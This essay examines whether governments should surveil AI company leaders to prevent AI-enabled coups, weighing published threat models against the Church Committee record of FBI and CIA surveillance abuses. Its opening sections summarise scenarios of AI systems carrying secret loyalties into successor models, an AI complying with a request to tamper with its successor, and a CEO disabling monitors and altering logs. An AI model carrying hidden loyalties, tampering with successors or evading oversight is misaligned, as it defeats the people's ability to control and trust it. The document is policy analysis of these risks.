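# Domestic intelligence abuses and the risks of state surveillance of AI company leaders

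## What watching the leaders of AI companies would involve

Some researchers fear that the leaders of a frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable AI systems of its time, could use those systems to seize political power. One possible response is for the state to watch the chief executives, founders, board members and senior staff who control the company. In the United States, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) or another agency that answers to the president would probably do this. The president could order the agency to uncover a plot inside a company, but could also order it to use the same powers to gather damaging information on a founder who funds the opposition or criticises the president in public.

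A *coup* is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group. In a *self-coup*, a leader who already holds office illegally extends their power, for instance by dissolving the legislature. *Coup-proofing* means the measures a government takes to make a coup against it harder, such as rival armed forces, loyalty tests and surveillance of possible plotters. *Domestic intelligence* is a state's secret gathering of information about people and groups inside its own borders, outside ordinary criminal investigation. The *executive* is the president or prime minister and the departments and agencies under them. A *predicate* is the set of facts an agency must have before it may open an investigation or use a given technique. The predicate for investigating a bank robbery is easy to state, but it is much harder to say which facts would justify investigating someone who might be planning a coup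 using a computer program and no human accomplices.

### Why company leaders might be able to stage a coup

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Coups have always needed people to carry them out, and in a settled democracy most soldiers will refuse and expect their comrades to refuse too. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. They describe three routes to such a coup, all involving systems well beyond those that existed when they wrote, which would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber-attack.

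The most open route is AI that is loyal to one leader. If AI systems that obey a single person replace soldiers, civil servants or engineers, that person no longer needs anyone's consent. This loyalty can begin without a plot. In one of Forethought's examples, a company builds an AI engineer that follows any legal instruction, because managers argued that further ethical limits would slow the work. The system later complies when someone asks it to tamper with its successor in a way no law forbids.

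Secret loyalties are harder to see, because a system that has one appears to serve its users while it works for someone else. A chief executive whose researchers are mostly AI systems could order them to build such a loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it to the generation after that, until systems with the same loyalty were running military equipment. In 2025 this would have taken a great deal of technical work by staff who might have noticed and objected, but with automated research those staff would no longer be involved.

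The remaining route is exclusive access. A handful of people might have capabilities in hacking, weapons design or political strategy that nobody else can match. They could break into automated military systems or build a force of their own. Raising a private army is now slow and visible, so governments can stop it early, but automated design and manufacture might make it fast and hard to detect. The force need not be large. Forethought points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other units from intervening. The routes also reinforce one another, since a leader with exclusive access to the best AI could more easily hide a secret loyalty from auditors with weaker tools.

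Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name heads of state and military officials as likely plotters, along with company leaders. In one of their scenarios a president keeps the most advanced hacking capabilities for a small circle, uses them to take over the army's robots, imposes martial law and disbands the legislature. This matters for any plan to monitor companies, because the official at the top of the monitoring agency also belongs to one of the groups they name.

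*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how a plot might grow inside a company. The head of the company and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to its next AI system before anyone outside knows what it can do. They may intend from the start to gain power, or drift into it. The system writes persuasive material for them, finds the psychological weak points of people in their way and plans complicated schemes. Ordinary corporate wrongdoing needs human intermediaries and leaves a paper trail, but a plot like this might leave very little of one.

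Outsiders could miss the warning signs because the company's progress might come from better software alone, without new data centres or large chip purchases that they could notice. Stix and colleagues illustrate the speed with a rough calculation. They take algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing a given result requires, to improve about threefold a year. If an internal AI system tripled that rate, which is an assumption rather than a measurement, efficiency would improve ninefold a year. That is a threefold improvement every six months, so the company would make a year's ordinary progress in half the time, and an inspector who came once a year would find two years' worth of change.

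Alex Kastner's longer scenario, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, has two details relevant to surveillance. The chief executive acts partly because he expects the government to nationalise his company or push him aside. After Chinese spies are discovered, he gets the access he needs by telling a few compliant employees the cover story that he is running a confidential investigation into insider threats. The scenario assumes, among other things, that developers can give AI the goals they want, that nobody can reliably check those goals, that one company has a commanding lead and that its head is hungry for power.

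A government deciding how seriously to take these risks would be relying mostly on arguments about future technology and invented scenarios. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, but acknowledges that competition might keep several companies level, or that runaway progress might never happen. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, quotes a researcher who called the head of one leading AI company power-hungry and willing to trade away national security for control of superintelligence. Most of the other people Harris and Harris asked broadly agreed. But anonymous opinions about a person's ambition would be weak grounds for an investigation, and many successful founders have former colleagues who would say something similar.

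The better case for monitoring is that the government may know too little about AI companies' systems and could come to depend on them. When Forethought's report appeared in April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal systems could do. A former company researcher told Harris and Harris that the government did not really know what was happening inside the laboratories. According to an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, if one company pulled far enough ahead, the police and the military might have to rely on its AI to protect them from that same AI. A government in that position could not wait for evidence of a crime, since by then it might be unable to respond.

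### A ladder of monitoring

From least to most intrusive, a government watching an AI company could require reports from the company, audit its models and use of computing power, vet its staff, collect data on named leaders, or use informants, wiretaps and covert action. Most published proposals call for the less intrusive measures.

Under company reporting, firms tell outsiders what their systems can do and how they use them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a mild version, a duty to disclose safety evaluations and plans for reducing risk, as summarised in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025). Forethought would go further and have companies report who uses their most powerful systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes reports on the danger that employees or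 contractors might misuse, steal or alter internal models. These would go mostly to regulators in confidence, because a public account of the defences would help an insider get round them. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for AI Action Plan* asks for a more familiar measure, antitrust enforcement against the concentration of AI in a few firms. All reporting is weaker when the suspects run the company, because they also control what goes into the report.

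Audits deal with part of that problem by letting outsiders inspect AI systems directly. Forethought calls for independent auditors to examine a model's internal workings, training data and code for hidden objectives. Companies would also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies in several places, so that later tampering would show. Several people would have to review code and approve sensitive access, under security rules that bind even the most senior staff. Stix and colleagues propose internal usage policies and an oversight board for systems that a company runs only for itself. Planned Obsolescence calls for companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and for a third party to verify this.

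These measures mostly examine machines, but they also monitor people to some extent. An access log records what a chief executive asked the system to do and when. Forethought also suggests that AI systems should alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup, which comes close to placing an informant in every conversation. But such an alert depends on a particular request to a particular system, and does not involve monitoring the person elsewhere.

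At its mildest, vetting means background checks and security clearances for people with access to the most sensitive systems. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends insider threat programmes, logs that nobody can alter, and exercises in which teams from the intelligence agencies test a company's defences. The AI Futures Project calls for tamper-proof oversight of all employees by the time AI can hide its goals and shape its successors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a June 2024 podcast interview quoted in the newsletter *Control Plane* that intelligence agencies would at the very least need to run security for the laboratories.

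Harris and Harris describe the most demanding form of vetting, which includes questions about where relatives live, detailed travel histories, continuous monitoring of staff and their communications, inspection of personal phones and laptops, and "active surveillance". They concede that such steps violate privacy and slow research. The steps are meant to prevent foreign espionage, above all by China, in a government-backed project that researchers would choose to join under those terms. Harris and Harris also worry about a chief executive plotting against the state, but they do not propose using these methods to catch one. They instead propose a chain of command with several independent approvals, protection for whistleblowers, and direct contact between overseers and technical staff.

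Collecting information on named leaders makes a person, rather than a job, the subject of the inquiry. An agency would open a file on a founder and fill it with bank records, travel, political donations, meetings and the names of friends. It could go further and use methods people usually associate with secret police: paying an informant in the leader's office, wiretapping a private phone, or secretly acting to damage the leader's standing. Searches of the web and research literature, but not the news, found no published proposal to use any of these against AI company leaders to guard against coups.

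The proposals seem to stop where they do for two reasons. The first is that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect many would-be plotters to be opportunists, who would act only if they found an easy chance, so removing the chance does more good than trying to read intentions. The second is distrust of the government itself. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that existing checks on military, intelligence and surveillance powers are already weak, and that cheap AI analysis of data could let a government prosecute its political enemies on a new scale. Forethought's coup report therefore recommends that information go to legislators from all major parties and to independent experts as well as to the executive. In that report, coup-proofing an AI project means dividing authority over it, not spying on its managers.

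Someone could object that reports and audits are too easy to defeat. Kastner's chief executive has monitors switched off and logs altered, and a government that relied on those logs would see nothing wrong. A wiretap or an informant might do better if he confided in a few lieutenants. But in the main version of the story he plans the operation with an AI system, and the employees who give him access believe they are helping to catch spies, so an informant among them would report an internal security investigation. Traditional surveillance methods can detect less of a plot the more it depends on AI instead of people, and AI is a new kind of coup risk because it makes a plot without people possible.

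The absence of a published proposal is also weak evidence of what a frightened government would do. Leicht's commentary in *Locked Down* already describes American officials moving control of AI policy from technology entrepreneurs towards the intelligence agencies.

### Collection, dissemination and covert action

The fullest public record of how such agencies have used this kind of power comes from the Church Committee, a United States Senate select committee chaired by Frank Church. In 1975 and early 1976, it investigated the intelligence agencies, particularly whether they threatened the rights of American citizens.

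The Church Committee's final report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), divides intelligence work into three activities. *Collection* means gathering information, through informants, wiretaps or opened letters, for example. *Dissemination* means passing that information to anyone else, such as other officials, the White House or the press. *Covert action* means secretly working to disrupt or discredit a target, and the FBI programme COINTELPRO became the best-known case. If the target were the head of an AI company, recording their private calls would be collection, sending the transcript to a presidential aide would be dissemination, and writing an anonymous letter to investors to force the leader out would be covert action.

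The committee recognised that the three overlap in practice, since agencies usually get the material they pass on or use from surveillance, but it still found the division useful for understanding past excesses and designing remedies. The division also helps in assessing the ladder, because even the lower rungs involve collection, and the harm depends heavily on what is then done with the information. Forethought's safeguard against a secret plot is to spread information about AI systems among many recipients. This is fairly safe for a model's test results, but if the information includes logs of what a named person asked an AI system in private, each additional official who receives it might leak it or find a use for it.

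The Church Committee credited some intelligence work with preventing bombings and foreign spying, but it objected to power that the target could neither see nor contest. Earlier episodes of repression in the United States, such as the prosecutions of people who spoke against the First World War, had mostly been public, and the victims could at least go to court. An AI company can likewise challenge a demand for its logs, but a founder under secret surveillance might lose a contract or a board seat without ever learning that the government was involved.

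## How investigations of suspected subversion begin and widen

In 1924 Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone limited the Bureau of Investigation, the forerunner of the FBI, to investigating conduct that federal law prohibited, and barred it from investigating people's opinions. Stone was reacting to the years around the First World War, when federal agents investigated war protesters, labour organisers and supposed revolutionaries, and arrested thousands of people in the Palmer raids of 1920. His rule lasted little more than a decade. The Church Committee found that FBI headquarters held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files fifty years after he issued it.

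### An order with an undefined word

President Franklin Roosevelt's administration revived domestic intelligence in 1936. It had good reason to worry, since Nazi Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union were all running intelligence operations in the United States. But the executive acted without a new law from Congress, according to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). Courts did not review the investigations either, because they were secret and did not lead to prosecutions. The legal basis was a clause in the Justice Department's budget law, dating from 1916, that allowed investigations of State Department matters. The FBI began investigating the Communist and Fascist movements after the Secretary of State asked it to.

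It is less clear what Roosevelt himself authorised. The FBI later claimed, relying on memorandums by its director, J. Edgar Hoover, that Roosevelt had told it to investigate "subversive activities" in general. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government agencies for Congress, reviewed the orders in *FBI Domestic Intelligence Operations* (1976) and concluded that Roosevelt was probably concerned only with organisations that had some foreign connection. His directives of 1939 and 1943 covered espionage, sabotage and breaches of the neutrality rules. The words "subversive activities" first appeared in a 1950 directive by President Truman, in which he wrongly stated that the earlier directives had included them. President Eisenhower repeated the phrase in 1953. The FBI could then cite presidential authority for investigating subversion, although on GAO's reading none of these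 presidents had clearly given it that duty.

The Church Committee read Roosevelt's order more broadly, as a vague instruction to investigate subversion, including conduct that officials admitted no statute covered. No president from Roosevelt to Kennedy defined "subversive."

In a 1940 passage that the Church Committee quotes, Attorney General Robert Jackson warned that there were "no definite standards" for subversive activity, as there are for murder or larceny. He wrote that people in office tend to regard anyone who would bring about a change of administration as subversive, and that help for poor people can look subversive to those whose property might pay for it. He added that "Republican" and "Democrat" had both once been terms of abuse for dangerous radicals.

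### From members to anyone in contact

Members of revolutionary parties were the obvious people to investigate. FBI officials told GAO that such parties watched and taught recruits for a long time before admitting them, so a full member presumably accepted that violence was inevitable. The FBI therefore tried to identify every member, partly because it feared that some would later take responsible jobs in government, industry or education. The manual also covered people who actively supported the subversive goals of a movement with no formal organisation. Without a membership list to check, an agent has to infer such support from what someone says and whom they know.

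The FBI then extended its inquiries to groups that subversives might influence. Under a programme called COMINFIL, short for communist infiltration, agents looked for Communist Party influence in other organisations, under headings such as "religion", "education" and "veterans' matters". An attempt to gain influence was enough for an inquiry, whether or not it succeeded. In 1969 informants reported on a meeting in a Virginia high school where Defense Department officials and others debated an anti-missile system. The Church Committee found that the FBI had apparently opened the case because a communist newspaper mentioned the meeting. In 1974 informants covered a conference on amnesty for Vietnam veterans, sponsored by church and civil liberties groups. The FBI had heard that a separate veterans' organisation, which it suspected was under communist or foreign influence, might try to control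 the conference.

Contact alone could also start an inquiry. The FBI manual gave agents 90 days to find out why a person was in touch with a known subversive, using only records and established sources. GAO reported that field offices followed neither the time limit nor the restrictions on sources. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) went further in Operation CHAOS, its search for foreign influence on American protest movements. It told its stations abroad that even casual contact between foreigners and American opponents of the Vietnam War, based only on shared interests, was a "subversive connection".

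As the FBI investigated more people, its grounds for investigating them became vaguer. In 1967 a member of a national commission on civil disorders asked the FBI to identify the number of black and white militants. The FBI responded by building a "rabble rouser" index of people with a "potential" for stirring up racial discord. In 1970 it ordered investigations of every Black Student Union, whether or not the group had ever taken part in disorder. Tom Charles Huston, who coordinated a White House plan that year to expand illegal surveillance, later told the Church Committee that the danger was that agents would move from "the kid with a bomb" to one carrying a picket sign, and then to one with the opposing candidate's bumper sticker.

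From 1973 the FBI manual tied each investigation to a criminal statute, such as the one against seditious conspiracy, but this did little to limit investigations. GAO found that agents copied almost the same paragraph into the file of everyone associated with a given group, stating that the group's activities "could involve" a violation. An internal FBI study had already concluded that the statutes would let the work continue largely unaltered.

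FBI investigations in GAO's sample were far more likely to confirm suspicions about a person when they began with strong evidence. GAO's auditors examined 797 cases on individuals that ten field offices had handled in 1974, and graded the evidence for opening each one. They estimated that 36 per cent of all such cases in those offices had begun on "soft" evidence. In the sampled cases that began this way, the FBI confirmed that the person was a leader, a member or prone to violence only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent in cases that began on "hard" evidence. Across all the cases, it failed to connect about half the people to a suspect group or its activities. The Attorney General had denied the auditors proper access to the files, so they could not guarantee that their findings were complete.

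### Why files stayed open

In 1941 the FBI began investigating the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the country's best-known civil rights organisation, officially to find out whether communists had infiltrated it. According to one FBI report, the inquiry started with a protest by 15 black mess attendants about discrimination in the Navy. Within the first year, an FBI report described a "strong tendency" in the NAACP to "steer clear of Communist activities", and the Church Committee found nothing from the following decades to contradict this.

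The investigation nevertheless spread to chapters across the country and lasted at least 25 years. The New York office sent headquarters a 137-page report on the association's leaders, membership, convention and stand against communism. An informant in Seattle obtained a list of branch officers and reported on people signing a petition to President Eisenhower. The Church Committee recounts that as late as 1966, the FBI telephoned a chapter and pretended to want to join in order to learn how many members it had.

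The Socialist Workers Party was a more plausible target because it openly used revolutionary language and allegedly had links abroad. The FBI began investigating it in 1940 and had not stopped by 1976. By then FBI officials had conceded that the party had committed no violent acts and that its rhetoric fell short of criminal incitement. Informants kept reporting its views on food prices and the war in Angola, its support for other parties' candidates, and whether its leaders were married. The revolutionary language may have justified an initial inquiry in 1940, but after three decades without violence, the leaders' marital status seems irrelevant to whether the party was dangerous.

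The clearest example of the FBI continuing to investigate someone its own agents had cleared is the case of an adviser to Martin Luther King Jr. The New York office investigated whether he was a communist sympathiser and concluded in April 1964 that he was not. Headquarters told the office to continue, acknowledging that there might be no evidence he was a communist but replying that "neither is there any substantial evidence that he is anti-Communist". The Church Committee called this "guilty until proven innocent". An innocent person could have satisfied headquarters only by publicly opposing communism, which nobody is obliged to do.

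An official who closed such a file risked being blamed if the target turned out to be a real plotter. A self-interested official would therefore keep the file open whenever that blame, multiplied by the chance that the target was dangerous, outweighed the burden of keeping it open. Each clean report lowered the chance, but never to zero. Secrecy kept the official's burden very small, because the target did not know about the file and so could not complain or sue, and most of the harm fell on the target instead.

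This is a simplification, and the written rules in one respect made it easier to close a case than to continue it. If a 90-day inquiry found nothing, an agent could end it without telling headquarters but needed approval to continue it. Field offices still overran the limit. Officials also tried to protect themselves from blame for keeping cases open. In the mid-1960s, Justice Department lawyers told the FBI that it had too little evidence of any crime by one group. The FBI continued anyway, and two years later asked the department to approve the investigation again to have the approval on record. The department agreed, although the group had not significantly changed.

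Pressure from presidents also made investigations harder to stop. The CIA concluded in 1967, 1968 and 1971 that foreign powers had little or no control over American protest, but Presidents Johnson and Nixon kept asking for more, and the agency widened its search after each negative answer. CIA director Richard Helms told the Church Committee that when a president keeps asking how an inquiry is going, the director feels obliged to improve the agency's performance.

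The FBI had many reasons to open files and few to close them, so the number of files grew. It opened 65,000 domestic intelligence files in 1972 alone. The total at headquarters understates how many people the FBI was watching, because a typical file covered more than one person or group and field offices kept other files. At one point the FBI also had a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. A separate count of more than 500,000 "subversive" investigations between 1960 and 1974 is a less reliable measure of scale because the FBI counted each lead that another field office followed up as a separate item, as the Church Committee explains in a note. Few of these investigations led to a prosecution.

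The growth in investigations could be reversed. The Attorney General issued written guidelines for domestic security work in April 1976, and a follow-up audit, GAO's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Conduct of Domestic Intelligence Operations* (1977), found that the number of people and groups under investigation had fallen substantially. GAO gave much of the credit to the guidelines and the Justice Department's reviews. However, the caseload had been falling since 1973, which GAO had earlier attributed mainly to a calmer political climate after American troops left Vietnam. The guidelines probably helped, but they were not tested during a comparable surge of unrest.

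### Possible warning signs in an AI company

An agency watching for a coup by company leaders would need to decide what counts as suspicious. Six signs seem plausible, and each has an ordinary explanation.

| Possible sign | Ordinary explanation | Position in United States law |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing what a model can do | Protecting trade secrets, or preventing theft | Usually lawful, unless a law or contract requires disclosure; lying to regulators or investors can be a crime |
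| Hoarding computing power | Training larger models, or expecting a shortage | Lawful |
| Lobbying | Seeking favourable rules | Protected political activity; many lobbyists must register |
| Political donations | The leader's own politics, or business interests | Protected political activity, within limits on amount and source |
| Hiring former military officers | Expertise in security and government contracts | Lawful, though ethics rules restrict some of their dealings with former colleagues |
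| Contacts with the military | Selling services, or discussing security | Lawful, and partly protected as speech; bribery and incitement to mutiny are crimes |

None of the six is a crime in itself. Lobbying and donations are how a company leader would lawfully seek a change of administration, and they are among the activities the First Amendment protects most strongly. An agency that treated them as evidence of a plot would be repeating the mistake Jackson described.

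In the 1970s FBI officials gave GAO their own list of signs that would justify an investigation. It included revolutionary rhetoric, noticeable growth in a revolutionary group's membership, buying and storing weapons, firearms practice and robbing banks to raise money. A sign helps an investigator only if plotters show it more often than other people do, so rhetoric and growth were poor signs, as lobbying is. A store of weapons was more useful because it distinguishes a political party from other parties. The nearest equivalent for an AI company would be computing power, but every frontier AI company buys as much of that as it can. Most large AI companies would show most of these six signs, so an agency would need another basis for choosing which leader to investigate, and it could easily use the leader's politics.

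Concealment is the most useful of the six, provided that the agency looks for specific acts. Falsifying a legally required safety report, or secretly changing a model after the government has bought it, would be the kind of conduct Stone had in mind. The weakness of his rule here is that an agency bound by it would have no grounds to investigate Forethought's case, in which an AI system lawfully tampers with its successor.

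Roosevelt's administration dealt with a similar gap by letting the FBI go beyond the statutes. Congress could instead make the dangerous act a crime, for instance by banning hidden loyalties in AI systems sold to the government. Agents would then be looking for a crime almost as definite as bank robbery. But a plot could begin before the law passed.

### Whether a few dozen leaders are a clearer target

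One could argue that the FBI went wrong because it was investigating movements, which have no clear boundaries. The leaders of frontier AI companies number perhaps a few dozen, and an agency could identify them by their posts, without asking what they believe or deciding who is "subversive". This is an advantage, because a list of chief executives and board members is much harder to expand than a label such as "agitator", which the FBI used.

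But it limits only where the inquiry starts. The Church Committee describes an informant in an antiwar group with 55 regular members and about 250 occasional supporters. She estimated that she had given the FBI nearly 1,000 names over 18 months. Of the people she named, 60 to 70 per cent belonged to other, peaceful groups that worked with hers, or were on its mailing list. That is about 18 names per regular member, and at the same rate, surveillance of 40 company leaders would produce around 720 names. The committee chose this case because it was striking, so the usual figure was probably lower. But the head of a large AI company is likely to know far more people than an antiwar activist did, and many of them would be investors, journalists, military officers and members of Congress.

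Investigators would also have reason to follow those contacts. A leader who wanted to seize power might need engineers with access to the models, or friends in the armed forces, so an agency could not rule out a conspiracy by looking at the leader alone. The CIA used this argument to justify its CHAOS database, arguing that it had to check every person in a protest group for foreign connections to know whether the group had significant foreign involvement.

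Such a file would be even harder to close if the suspected plot relied on AI. Because the plot might need no human accomplices, a year of wiretaps that revealed none would be only weak evidence of innocence. An agent who recommended closing the file could get much the same answer from headquarters as the New York office got in 1964.

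## How presidents used intelligence files on politicians, scientists and business leaders

The FBI's files became politically useful when the bureau passed their contents to the White House. *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information*, a chapter of the Church Committee's 1976 report, traces this practice back almost to the start of modern domestic intelligence. In 1940 President Roosevelt had the FBI file the names of people who sent the White House critical telegrams. The chapter gives examples from every presidency from Roosevelt to Nixon, but the committee judged that the misuse was more extensive under Johnson, a Democrat, and Nixon, a Republican, than under earlier presidents.

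### Name checks

The usual method was a *name check*, in which the FBI searched its existing files for information on a person without investigating whether it was true. An aide gave the FBI a name, and the FBI looked it up in its general index and sent a summary to the White House. Thomas Bishop, a former assistant director who handled these requests, testified that the White House received "every piece of information in our files". Some of it was very old. When a human relations council in Knoxville, Tennessee, accused the FBI of racial discrimination in 1960, the FBI checked the names of the council's board members and sent the Attorney General personal allegations and political affiliations, some dating back to the late 1930s.

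Cartha DeLoach, the FBI's liaison with Johnson's White House, told a Church Committee hearing in 1975 that many requests for name checks concerned people the president wanted to appoint to a post or invite to a state function. But Johnson's aide Bill Moyers used the same procedure in the last days of the 1964 election campaign to request checks on everyone employed in the Senate office of Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate. The FBI reported information on two of them.

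In February 1967, after seven senators criticised the bombing of North Vietnam, another aide, Marvin Watson, asked the FBI what it had on each of them. The FBI replied with a "blind" memorandum, one that did not name its author. Much of the content was trivial or public, such as Senator Joseph Clark's statement to the press that the FBI was one of three major threats to America, and Senator George McGovern's speech at a rally sponsored by a pacifist group. A potentially more damaging entry repeated a report that a third senator took up controversial subjects to increase demand for his paid speeches. The memorandum did not identify the accuser or indicate whether anyone had checked the claim.

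Johnson's staff also asked the FBI for name checks on people who had sent telegrams against the war, signers of a letter supporting an antiwar senator, and well-known journalists such as the NBC commentator David Brinkley. They asked about people who had written books criticizing the Warren Commission, the official inquiry into President Kennedy's assassination, and some of the replies contained derogatory information about the writers' personal lives. In 1966 Watson had the FBI watch televised Senate hearings on Vietnam and compare the senators' statements with the Communist Party line. DeLoach later testified that he and his colleagues thought this was outside the FBI's jurisdiction, but that Hoover wanted it done because he considered it a request from the president.

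The White House tried to keep some of these requests off the record. Watson told DeLoach to address replies to a more junior staff member, so that anyone who saw them would not suspect that Watson or Johnson had asked. Watson also passed on an order from Johnson that the FBI keep no record of an inquiry. The inquiry concerned five officials involved in secretly recording Bobby Baker, a former Johnson aide on trial, and any ties they had to Johnson's rival Robert Kennedy. DeLoach ignored the order and wrote a memorandum, which is how the committee knew about it.

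The committee could document what the White House requested much better than how it used the information. DeLoach testified that he never asked how it was used. Bishop argued that passing files to the president was proper because the information stayed inside the executive branch and no law or Justice Department policy forbade it. He added that even a statute "wouldn't have made a bit of difference" when the president or Attorney General wanted something. If he was right, a rule that let an agency collect information on AI company leaders only to detect coups would do little to protect them once the files existed.

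One inquiry became public by mistake. Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, requested a name check on Daniel Schorr, a CBS reporter, but the FBI thought he wanted a full background investigation and began interviewing people. White House officials then falsely claimed that they were considering Schorr for a government job. A name check would have involved no interviews, so Schorr would probably never have learned of it.

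### Requests with a security reason

Some presidents had a better reason for requesting intelligence. About a week before the 1968 presidential election, Johnson began to suspect that South Vietnam's government might sabotage his peace talks in Paris to help Richard Nixon, whom it expected to take a harder line against the North. He believed that Anna Chennault, a prominent Republican, was urging South Vietnamese officials to stay away from the talks until after the vote. Secret interference in wartime negotiations would have been serious under any president. The FBI later said it had been checking whether she had broken laws on foreign agents and neutrality.

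FBI officials did not want to tap Chennault's telephone because, according to the committee staff report *Warrantless FBI Electronic Surveillance*, they feared embarrassment if anyone discovered they were watching a well-known Republican. They tapped the South Vietnamese embassy instead, with Attorney General Ramsey Clark's approval, to hear her when she called. Agents also followed her, though Clark said he had not known this. The tap began on 29 October and ran until 6 January 1969, two months after the election.

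The inquiry soon extended to the Republican ticket. Late one night, a White House aide asked DeLoach to find out whom Nixon or his running mate, Spiro Agnew, had telephoned during a stop in Albuquerque, New Mexico. When DeLoach refused to contact the telephone company at that hour, Johnson came on the line and reminded him who was commander in chief. Hoover at first told DeLoach to keep refusing, but ordered the check the next day. The only calls the FBI identified came from Agnew's staff. Johnson's vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, was Nixon's opponent, so the same information could protect the peace talks and help the president's party. Neither the FBI nor the Attorney General could separate the two purposes.

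Johnson also suspected that foreign officials were behind much of the criticism of his Vietnam policy, including the Senate hearings. At his request, the FBI reviewed its existing surveillance of foreign missions, including wiretaps, and compiled a 67-page list of the missions' contacts with members of Congress and congressional staff since July 1964. It sent him updates every two weeks from May 1966 until he left office. Nixon's staff revived the practice in 1970, apparently because a senator had complained of growing foreign interest in Congress. The FBI could truthfully say that it had not targeted any legislator, since it had only recorded those who spoke to foreigners it was already monitoring. The head of an AI company who negotiates with foreign governments over data centres or chip sales would often appear in such records.

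In other cases the FBI started with a reasonable task but did not filter out the political information it collected. In 1956 Hoover wrote to President Eisenhower's White House about the risk of racial violence in the South. His later reports covered the NAACP's lobbying plans, including which senators its allies intended to visit. In August 1964 about 30 agents went to the Democratic convention in Atlantic City, officially to help protect Johnson and prevent disorder. The most delicate issue at the convention was whether a mostly black delegation from Mississippi should replace the all-white official one. The agents had a wiretap on Martin Luther King's hotel room and a hidden microphone in the offices of two civil rights groups. Through these they learned which governors the challengers hoped would pressure the White House, and DeLoach passed this to Johnson's aide Walter Jenkins. An unsigned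 memorandum in Johnson's presidential library describes what King's side planned for a meeting with the president. Jenkins and DeLoach both denied that the operation had a political purpose, and Jenkins said he had not known about the bugging.

DeLoach said in his defence that the FBI did not decide what was political, and that "we passed on all data". Yet the FBI could make this distinction when Hoover wanted it to. In 1968 an aide to Humphrey asked for a similar squad at the Democratic convention in Chicago. Hoover refused, and told his Chicago office to report only "extreme action or violence" and keep out of anything political, an instruction the agents in Atlantic City had not received.

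### The 17 wiretaps

On 9 May 1969 the *New York Times* reported that American aircraft were secretly bombing Cambodia. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, telephoned Hoover that morning and asked him to find the source. By evening the FBI had tapped the home of Morton Halperin, a member of Kissinger's staff, before the Attorney General had approved it in writing. The next day Kissinger's assistant, Alexander Haig, brought the FBI a list of four people to tap, including Halperin. According to an FBI memorandum, Haig wanted "no record maintained". Haig later denied this and said he had only asked the FBI to avoid unnecessary paperwork. By the end of 1970 the list had grown to 14 officials and three journalists.

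Finding the source of a military leak was a legitimate aim, but it did not explain every wiretap. Two of the targets were White House advisers on domestic affairs who had no foreign policy duties and apparently no access to secret foreign policy papers. A third was a speechwriter. On another tap, the FBI had overheard him agreeing to brief a reporter on a speech about welfare reform and sharing federal revenue with the states. The FBI's records contain no security reason for tapping any of the three. William Ruckelshaus, who became acting director of the FBI in 1973, thought officials had relaxed their standards once they saw how easy it was to get a tap.

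The taps also continued long after they had stopped serving their stated purpose. Two months after the one on Halperin began, a senior FBI official wrote that it had produced nothing significant about the leak. The tap ran for another 19 months. The White House kept listening after Halperin left the government, lost access to its secrets, and began advising Senator Edmund Muskie, then the leading Democratic contender to run against Nixon.

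According to *Warrantless FBI Electronic Surveillance*, the 17 taps did not identify anyone who had leaked national security information. The White House did learn from them how senators might vote on an anti-missile system, who was helping to write a press release against Nixon, and that Johnson would not back Muskie. The FBI also reported on the targets' marriages, drinking and sex lives. Nixon privately dismissed the material as "gossip and bull", but from May 1970 the summaries went to Haldeman, who handled politics, instead of Kissinger.

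The committee found a clear example of how the White House used the wiretaps. Hoover reported that Clark Clifford, a former defence secretary, was planning a magazine article against Nixon's Vietnam policy. One aide wrote that the White House could now "counteract this article in any number of ways", and Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman called the report "the kind of early warning we need more of". Clifford was one of the best-connected lawyers in Washington, but the report allowed the administration to prepare its answer before he published anything. The correspondence survived in White House files, but an official had removed the tap records from FBI headquarters, apparently on Nixon's instructions. Ruckelshaus found them in a safe in Ehrlichman's outer office in May 1973.

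Kennedy's administration had used the same method on a smaller scale. In 1961 the FBI tapped the home of Lloyd Norman, a *Newsweek* reporter, because of an article on American military plans in Germany. The FBI had no evidence that he had seen a secret document, and most of the people it interviewed thought a well-informed reporter could have written the article without one. In at least eight leak investigations between 1960 and 1972, the FBI tapped or bugged nearly 30 Americans, and its memorandums record no case in which the surveillance found the source.

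### Unrequested reports and the fear of files

Hoover sometimes sent the White House political information it had not requested. He sent Truman's staff a report on a former Roosevelt aide who was trying to influence appointments. Eisenhower's staff received the advance text of a labour leader's speech and news of a reception that Eleanor Roosevelt planned to hold for the head of a civil rights group. Johnson's staff received a summary of FBI files on the author of a play that satirised the president. Francis Biddle, Attorney General under Roosevelt, admitted in his memoirs that he had enjoyed hearing Hoover's stories about the private lives of other cabinet members.

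*Political Abuse of Intelligence Information* attributes this partly to the FBI's need for political support. An agent at Atlantic City recalled that after a long call with Jenkins, apparently about Johnson's image, DeLoach said it might have sounded political but "this doesn't do the Bureau any harm". Because Hoover gave information to both parties, a new president had some reason to keep him. Hoover also warned Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, that a group planned to publish allegations about President Kennedy's personal life. The warning was useful, but it also showed the Kennedys that Hoover knew what the allegations were.

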